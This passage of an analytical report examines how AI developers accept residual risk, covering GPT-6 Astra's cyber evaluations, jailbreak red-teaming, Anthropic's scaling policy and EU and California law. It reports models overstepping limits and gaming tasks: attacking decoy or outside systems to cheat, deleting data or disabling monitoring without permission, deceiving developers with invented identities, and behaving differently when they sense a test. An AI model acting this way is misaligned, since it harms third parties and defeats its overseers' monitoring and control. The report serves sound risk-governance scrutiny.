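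OpenAI's strongest evidence came from longer trials on real products. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

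These trials covered a browser and an operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular, the security company that ran the FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench tests, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The rating therefore involved some judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious option, which required it to apply stronger safeguards.

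### What the refusal figures measure

Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. This makes the test hard, but it also exaggerates the improvement, because Sol faced prompts aimed at weaknesses like its own. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks.

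The test used a limited number of prompts, so OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's cyber score. Astra refused at least 94.7% of requests in each of the four other categories, which cover biology and violence. Its refusal rate was lowest in cyber, the only field where OpenAI rates it Critical. Cyber requests may be harder to judge because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

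OpenAI tested Astra without its other safeguards, and real attackers can adapt and try again, so the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is not the share of attackers who would succeed. The test also does not measure how many people will attack or how much damage they would do.

The refusal rates do not show whether Astra left more or less risk than Sol. The share of requests that got past the model fell by a factor of about 4.8. If Astra made each successful attacker 2.5 times as dangerous, matching the ratio of FrontierCyber challenges the two models solved, the risk would fall by almost half. If it made them ten times as dangerous, a possible reading of the Sandbox Bench scores, the risk would double. Neither ratio measures danger, and both models have other safeguards, but a stronger model needs better safeguards to keep the residual risk the same.

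### The other layers

OpenAI also tested the model together with its safeguards. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Known jailbreaks did not produce working attacks on ExploitBench, but new jailbreaks got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks.

Four private companies then attacked the safeguards, knowing more than an ordinary user would, such as which layer had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require it to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the work. This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. Even if each team had a 53% chance of success, all four would fail about 5% of the time. The result is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because each team could try many times.

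OpenAI loosens the safeguards for vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, compared with 2.4% without it. Astra still completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. For these users, the residual risk depends mostly on OpenAI's vetting and on whether someone steals an account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

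OpenAI gives much less detail about how it protects the model itself from theft. It lists encrypted copies of the weights, access controls, limits on outgoing data and dedicated systems for detecting theft, but does not say which attackers these could stop. More than a year before Astra, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that nobody could judge a level of security from general principles like those in Appendix C. The same objection applies here, and it matters more for a Critical model because a thief would get Astra without the monitoring around it.

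### Harm without a malicious user

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to stop Astra from causing harm on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a nearby decoy system. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

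In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitors flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Serious actions include deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Astra's rate was about one per 1,600 tasks, but even a low rate can produce many such actions when a model is widely used. If customers gave Astra a million similar tasks a day, there would be about 630 a day. Nearly all of them would fall far short of severe harm, and the actual number may differ because customers' tasks are not the same as those of OpenAI's staff.

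The UK AI Security Institute got less reassuring results, which OpenAI published in the system card. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by writing malicious code for open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so the institute could not tell whether Astra would behave the same way in a real setting.

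Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and found that it expressed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, but was confident enough in its alignment results to release the model.

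That confidence has some support, since Astra did better than Sol in nearly all of OpenAI's alignment tests. But OpenAI ran most of those tests itself, the outside testers had little time, and Astra often detected that it was being tested. The results are good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but much weaker evidence of how often it would cause serious harm.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the remaining risk

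The system card's safeguards chapter is a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI's staff must assess the residual risk. The summary contains no such assessment, whether as a probability, a range or a word such as "low".

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them slow and difficult. It also says its monitor for misaligned behaviour may miss some cases, and because the monitor runs while the model works, harm can happen before it steps in. On 1 September OpenAI had promised to be "transparent about what risks remain". It named the risks but did not estimate their size.

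OpenAI says it left out details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak method but a poor one to withhold an overall rating, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from "low" or "moderate".

According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group used the Safeguards Report to make its recommendation, and leadership used it to decide that the safeguards were good enough to release Astra to the public. OpenAI does not say whether the chief executive or a designee made this decision. It also does not quote the recommendation or say whether any member of the group disagreed. By releasing the model, leadership accepted whatever risk remained, though OpenAI wrote only that the safeguards were sufficient.

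It is also unclear whether the board's directors reviewed the Astra release beforehand. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to go over its findings with the board's Safety and Security Committee, but its account of the Astra decision does not mention the committee.

### The case under MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4

The Astra documents cover much of what NIST asks for in the first four outcomes of its Manage function, but the gaps are mostly about residual risk:

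| Outcome | What OpenAI has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1.1: whether to proceed | The main pauses, the restart and the release; the judgment that the safeguards suffice | Full criteria for restarting training; a weighing of benefits against the remaining risk |
| MANAGE 1.2: which risks come first | The Critical rating; three catastrophic scenarios | How likely each scenario is |
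| MANAGE 1.3: the response | Safeguards, delays and limits on access | Any transfer of risk; an explicit acceptance |
| MANAGE 1.4: residual risk | Known weaknesses and gaps in monitoring | The level of residual risk |

For MANAGE 1.1, OpenAI has one of the fullest public records of a developer slowing down and starting again. OpenAI also explains why defenders need a model like Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But it never weighs that benefit against a specific amount of harm, so readers cannot tell how bad the risk would have had to be for OpenAI to cancel the release.

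OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios, which bear on MANAGE 1.2: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It describes the possible impact well but gives no likelihoods, so readers cannot tell which scenario worries OpenAI most or whether it spent its effort accordingly.

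Of the responses listed in MANAGE 1.3, OpenAI mostly used mitigation. It avoided some risk for a time by delaying training and the release, and it still avoids some by keeping Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the general public. The Astra documents do not describe insurance or any other transfer of risk, and OpenAI accepted the risk it did not mitigate or avoid.

OpenAI meets MANAGE 1.4 best for companies that build products on Astra. It tells them that the monitor for misaligned behaviour does not cover Chat Completions, a programming interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. It also warns that it cannot automatically pause some requests made through another interface. These warnings are more useful to a company than a general rating would be, because the company can respond by choosing a different interface or adding its own checks.

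People who never use Astra also get some protection, because OpenAI reports the software flaws that the model finds in tests to the maintainers. But a hospital or power company deciding how much to spend on its defences cannot learn from the system card how likely OpenAI thinks an attack is.

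## On what grounds may a developer accept a risk that the public bears?

The bank's head of retail lending accepted that two customers a month would lose money. Those customers had chosen the bank, could ask its staff instead of the chatbot, and could claim compensation. The bank also risked losing customers, which gave it a reason to keep the number low. NIST's idea of risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk for its own objectives, fits this case well.

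It fits a frontier developer badly. Suppose the invented attack with 2,000 deaths struck people at random from a world population of 8 billion. A developer with 5,000 employees would suffer less than a millionth of the deaths on average, while collecting all the revenue from the model. It also could not be sure of compensating the victims. Executives who accept a risk of human extinction bear it themselves, but so do billions of people who get no salary or stock in return.

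No developer could ask everyone exposed to a risk for permission, and if each person had a veto, nobody could build a power station or drive a car. Regulators therefore settle for something weaker than consent, such as a limit on the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, who at least know about the danger and are paid for it, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk.

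The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more general test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). His test allows exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, because most pedestrians also ride in cars or buses and eat food delivered by lorry.

Frontier developers defend accepting a risk that the public bears by arguing that the risk is low, that the benefits outweigh it, or that rivals would impose much the same risk anyway, and none of these arguments depends on anyone's consent.

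### "The risk is low"

Anthropic relies mainly on the argument that the risk is low. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it judged the risk from each of its priority threats to be low and wrote that its discussion of benefits "may become more load-bearing" if risks rise.

If the risk really is low, this is the fairest of the three arguments. People who face a negligible extra risk have little to complain about, even if they get nothing in return. The British "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year rests on much the same reasoning.

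But a risk that a company calls low may not be low by that standard. Anthropic's high estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with a new biological weapon was about 0.2% a year, before it considered its own models and safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that the company expects such an event could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If it killed ten times as many people, about 200 million, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would be 0.002 × 1/40, or 1 in 20,000. That is half the British limit for an imposed risk and 50 times the broadly acceptable level. The contribution of Anthropic's models would be broadly acceptable only if they accounted for less than a fiftieth of this risk. Their share may well be that small, but the company has not published an estimate of it.

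The argument also needs good evidence, and Anthropic's evidence has sometimes been weak. The staff survey behind its "very low" risk rating for automated research covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also overlooked the lapse in the biological classifiers when it made its February risk rating for known weapons.

In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating but, as Axios reports, was not slowing development broadly. The rise was small, so continuing was not unreasonable in itself. However, the company's policy sets no rating at which it would have to stop.

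### Low now, above 10% within a decade

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported this in its newsletter *AISN #81*, along with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

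Hubinger's two judgments can both be right, because the low rating covers models that exist now, while the 10% also covers whatever developers may build over the next ten years. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 5,000 this year and doubles every year. Over ten years it adds up to about 19%, and roughly half of that comes from the final year. (Even 1 in 5,000 is twice the British limit for a risk imposed on the public, so a company that called it "low" would be using the word generously.)

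When Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report, they accept the risk of the models it covers. But those models also affect later AI development. Rivals can train on the models' outputs, Anthropic's research ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole industry. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges all these effects in its August report. In February, Anthropic called them a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding of low risk.

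Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could therefore approve every model this year as low-risk and still be contributing to a more than one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. They would have to justify that contribution by the benefits, or by what rivals would do anyway, because the low rating cannot justify it.

### "The benefits outweigh it"

To justify the risks, Anthropic described in February three kinds of benefit that it thinks depend on its being a leading developer:

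- It can put extra effort into especially useful applications. It gives non-profits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature and similar tools in the previous 28 days.
- It can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and pass them on to other developers and to regulators.
- It can inform the public and advise governments with more credibility than an outsider. It supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, for example.

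Anthropic counts as a benefit only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. This is to its credit, because a company that claimed every medical use of AI as its own benefit would pass almost any test weighing benefits against risks. Anthropic also writes that it does not want to keep its position "at all costs".

The August report added newer examples, such as the delayed release of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Mowshowitz finds some merit in several of these claims and sees both sides of the argument, but he objects that the company obviously can't be objective about whether its own work should continue.

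Anthropic also doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks, so readers can't tell whether the benefits exceed the risks by a large or small margin, or how much the risk would have to grow to change the conclusion.

Even an accurate total would leave out who gains and who loses. Suppose a model raises everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million, which means 8,000 expected deaths a year, but speeds up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year. The benefits exceed the harm by 12,000 lives a year. But if the new treatments reach only the richest billion people, the other seven billion bear 7,000 of the expected deaths and gain nothing. The project passes a cost-benefit test but fails Hansson's, because the system does not work to most people's advantage. The developer could address this by making the treatments more widely available, but not by increasing the total benefit to the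 same billion people.

Governments also approve projects that harm some people and help others, but they usually have to hear objections first, and voters can remove them afterwards. People outside Anthropic have no comparable power over its decision.

### "Others would impose it anyway"

The third argument is that a model adds little marginal risk, because attackers could switch to a rival's. Holding it back would then sacrifice the benefits and protect nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for this argument in their frameworks, OpenAI in section 4.3 and Anthropic in its rules for Risk Reports:

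| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which could significantly raise the baseline risk | Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
| What the company may do | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that field | Continue |
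| Conditions | The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; OpenAI announces it; its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to validate this | The Risk Report compares Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explains how this affected the decision, discusses the benefits of continuing, and lists what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation |

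OpenAI limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Anthropic mostly requires itself to explain its decision, though its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI's limits are looser than they look, because one only requires its safeguards to stay "more protective" than a rival's, and the rival may have almost none. The other rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, so it depends on what counts as meaningful. If a 10% rise does not count, and ten developers each cause one in turn, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰).

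### Ten developers

Suppose the public would tolerate a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole. Ten developers each accept a marginal risk of 0.1% and keep to that limit.

The total risk depends on the kind of danger. If each company's model might escape its control, the ten risks are separate and add up to about 1% a year, five times what the public would tolerate. Over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%, even though each company can truthfully report that it stayed within its limit.

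With misuse, attackers may instead be able to substitute one model for another. Suppose one poorly protected model is enough to create the same 1% risk, and all ten are poorly protected. Each developer then calculates that its own model adds no risk, because attackers could use any of the other nine.

| | Separate risks | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk each developer reports | 0.1% | 0% |
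| Sum of the ten reports | 1% | 0% |
| Actual total | About 1% | 1% |
| Total if one developer withdraws | About 0.9% | 1% |
| Total if all ten withdraw | 0% | 0% |

When the developers' models are substitutes, the risks they report add up to zero even though the public faces a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. A regulator could see the problem by adding up the reports only if the risks were separate. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. By that standard, none of the ten developers can excuse itself on the grounds that its own model makes no difference.

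Marginal risk is still a sensible measure for a developer that can't influence its rivals, but leading developers do influence theirs, through the standards they set and the investment they attract. The marginal-risk argument is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse, because a rival's unsafe model does not make a developer's own model any less likely to escape.

A limit on the total would keep the developers' separate risks from adding up to more than 0.2%. If the ten shared that limit equally, each could impose 0.02% of separate risk. But someone would have to divide it among them and decide how much risk an eleventh developer could impose.

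### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment" to keep the risks from its models "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this promise in Version 3 because of the collective action problem described earlier. It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that a pause by one careful company could increase that total.

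The earlier promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

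Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a longer defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One of his reasons is that the evidence is inconclusive. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic could not make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low, but it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused inside it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

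Karnofsky also describes pressure on the risk assessments. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way of building the required safeguards in time. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

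These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. In a collective action problem, everyone would prefer joint restraint but nobody wants to go first. But Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors will rarely apply, and only regulation can hold the others back. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic has done less to get stronger rules than its own argument requires.

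### The charge of broken promises

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. One critic who replied to Karnofsky recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of it.

Mowshowitz also objects to what replaced the promise. Anthropic judges its own safety arguments and can change the rules at any time, and the policy does not require anyone to show that a model is safe before Anthropic releases it. He concludes that the public has to trust the company.

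Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but answers that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that people should judge the changes on their merits. He preferred revising the policy and openly explaining why to keeping the promise until it became inconvenient and then using the exception. Other companies would have learned from the latter that such promises are easy to drop. He also thinks that "we can't leave this up to the companies" is true and useful for regulators to hear.

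Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more, which they prefer. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that a company's admission of unacceptable risk in a report would attract far less attention than a pause. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

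The critics are right that something was lost. Anthropic may have kept to the letter of its policy because of the footnote, but the prominent summary of version 2.2 did not include the footnote's condition, and the company let people rely on that summary. A public promise is one of the few partial substitutes for consent, because it tells people in advance what a company will not do to them. It can't serve that purpose if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes burdensome.

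The evidence so far supports Karnofsky's case for more honest reporting fairly well. In August, Anthropic raised its risk ratings and disclosed several embarrassing failures. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong about them. But some of the old pressure to understate risk remains, because the marginal-risk rules apply only if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is "high", and it can avoid them by choosing a lower rating.

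Karnofsky also predicted that such a policy would not lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra is some evidence against this, since it lasted for weeks and the company described the cost as great. But Karnofsky had in mind a much longer pause, possibly lasting years.

### Has anyone used the clauses?

Neither company appears to have invoked its marginal-risk clause by early December 2026. Karnofsky wrote in February that, in his opinion, Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with high-risk systems. The July version of Anthropic's policy still describes the situation that worries the company as one that "has not yet arisen". In August the company discussed both absolute and marginal risk but rated the absolute risk from its models as low, so it did not need the clause. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and its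 publications about Astra contain no such announcement.

Developers use the same reasoning less formally. Moonshot judged Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by whether it would be better at hacking than existing models, and Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if rivals don't protect similar models any better. Anthropic made a similar point when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, because every ordinary safeguards review under its framework includes the "baseline risk from other deployments". It does not have to announce this or show that its safeguards are better than a rival's, so outsiders would probably not find out if a competitor's weak safeguards changed its decision.

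## What do laws and codes require before a developer accepts residual risk?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice explains how to do this and treats risk acceptance as a separate step with its own rules.

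The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show how they do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

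### Accepting a risk under the EU code

The rules on risk acceptance are in the chapter on safety and security, which the institute also hosts online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

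The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, using criteria that it must describe and justify in its framework. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has a plan for a more dangerous model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a measurable sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would need security at RAND's SL3 before developing such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

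The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers bypass. Suppose a model solves five-hour challenges half the time, which puts it below METR's eight-hour tier. If better prompting might raise the five hours to seven, and training planned for after the release might add two more, a cautious developer would treat the model as having reached the tier. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so another developer could estimate that the same training will add only half an hour and treat the model as below the tier.

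A developer that has signed the code may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

This is a real duty to stop, but the developer chooses the level of risk at which it applies. A company can also update its framework at any time if it records what changed and why, and sends the new version within five business days to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It could therefore still loosen a standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, but the regulator would know about it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is somewhat too optimistic in arguing that fixing the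 criteria in advance at least keeps companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

The code also allows one argument from marginal risk. A developer does not have to follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could already download a more capable model.

### Who is responsible inside the company

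The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. Some people manage the risk, others monitor it and support those managing it, a board or independent body oversees the process, and auditors or similar staff assure that body that the process works. The code does not name one person who must sign off on accepting the risk, but the developer must describe how it made the decision.

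A company is presumed to meet this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. It can use other arrangements, but then it loses that presumption. Companies don't always separate these jobs. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer while serving as its chief science officer. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in July 2026 could cause a similar problem if the executive who leads both also monitors the risk.

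### Who can challenge the decision

The developer must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. This has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
- foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
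- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators.

The third item requires a statement of residual risk, which can be in words rather than numbers. The AI Office gets the unredacted report unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, and only if the developer considers one necessary under the code.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the developer must send the justification without delay. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, so people may already be exposed to the risk by the time it disagrees with a developer's decision.

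The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. If these are not enough, it can demand information and access to the model, or require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

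The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30. In response to a question about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with specific incidents.

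In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organisations, because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays this report and adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. None of the reported steps up to early December went beyond requests for information.

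Other people can report concerns but cannot overrule the developer. Any person or company can complain to the AI Office, which has separate channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The code gives independent evaluators access to a released model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. It also normally bars developers from delaying the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

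The AI Office may not have enough staff to check developers' long, technical justifications, in which case it would mostly have to accept their word. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

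### How OpenAI applies the code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its public summary for the EU and the framework that California requires. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and uses the newer document to apply parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

In Section 2.3, OpenAI describes how it decides "whether to accept residual risk". It compares the model with its risk tiers, considers the scale and probability of harm, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and includes a safety margin. It treats a test result as a minimum for what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further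 safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI promises a written justification that takes account of advice from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. It gives no examples of the conditions under which the justification may fail, but one might be a published jailbreak that the company cannot fix within two days. A condition like that would give staff a reason to reopen the decision before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI does not promise to publish the justification, so only the regulator can be sure of seeing the conditions.

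OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk or for the size of its safety margin. It calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but describes them in words such as "substantial capability uplift". It has predetermined test scores that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but doesn't include them in the framework. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four listed risks, but doesn't give the estimates.

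Harmful manipulation is the exception. OpenAI lists no tiers for this risk and calls its approach "exploratory", arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since influence campaigns depend on how people use a model at scale. But the code lets a developer use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the four, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. Based on the published text, OpenAI therefore appears not to meet the code's requirement.

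GPT-6 Astra creates a second gap. The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI's May 2026 text has no cyber tier above Tier 3. OpenAI says Astra has reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 has nearly the same wording as that threshold. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, it needs a fourth tier that describes a still more dangerous model and the safeguards it would require. In September the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available there.

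The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has the oversight role that the code calls for. This board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both receive material changes to the framework, but OpenAI does not say that either must approve them. Since OpenAI Ireland is the EU provider, its directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, though the framework does not describe such a power. Directors of a subsidiary may also find it hard to reject a launch that the parent company's chief executive has approved.

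OpenAI says its approach is informed by the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but doesn't explain which NIST outcomes it follows or how. Mentioning these standards does help with California's requirement that large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have made the same commitments under the code, but their main safety frameworks match different parts of it. Anthropic's Risk Reports already describe residual risk in words and come out at least every six months, as often as the code normally requires an updated report on a company's most capable models. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks by users or for manipulation, and the code requires tiers for both. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic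 published separately in December 2025 to meet California's law, does cover cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's framework has critical capability levels for manipulation as well as for weapons and cyberattacks, so it covers a risk that OpenAI's does not. Its safety cases could also supply much of the justification that a Model Report needs. However, its test of an "acceptable level" of residual risk is as undefined as OpenAI's. The unredacted reports that the three companies send to the AI Office may be more specific.

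### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

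A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

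SB 53 does not limit residual risk. A developer could comply by writing that it will release a model whenever its chief executive considers the risk acceptable, and then following that rule. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer cannot publish a rating of "low" that it knows is wrong. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

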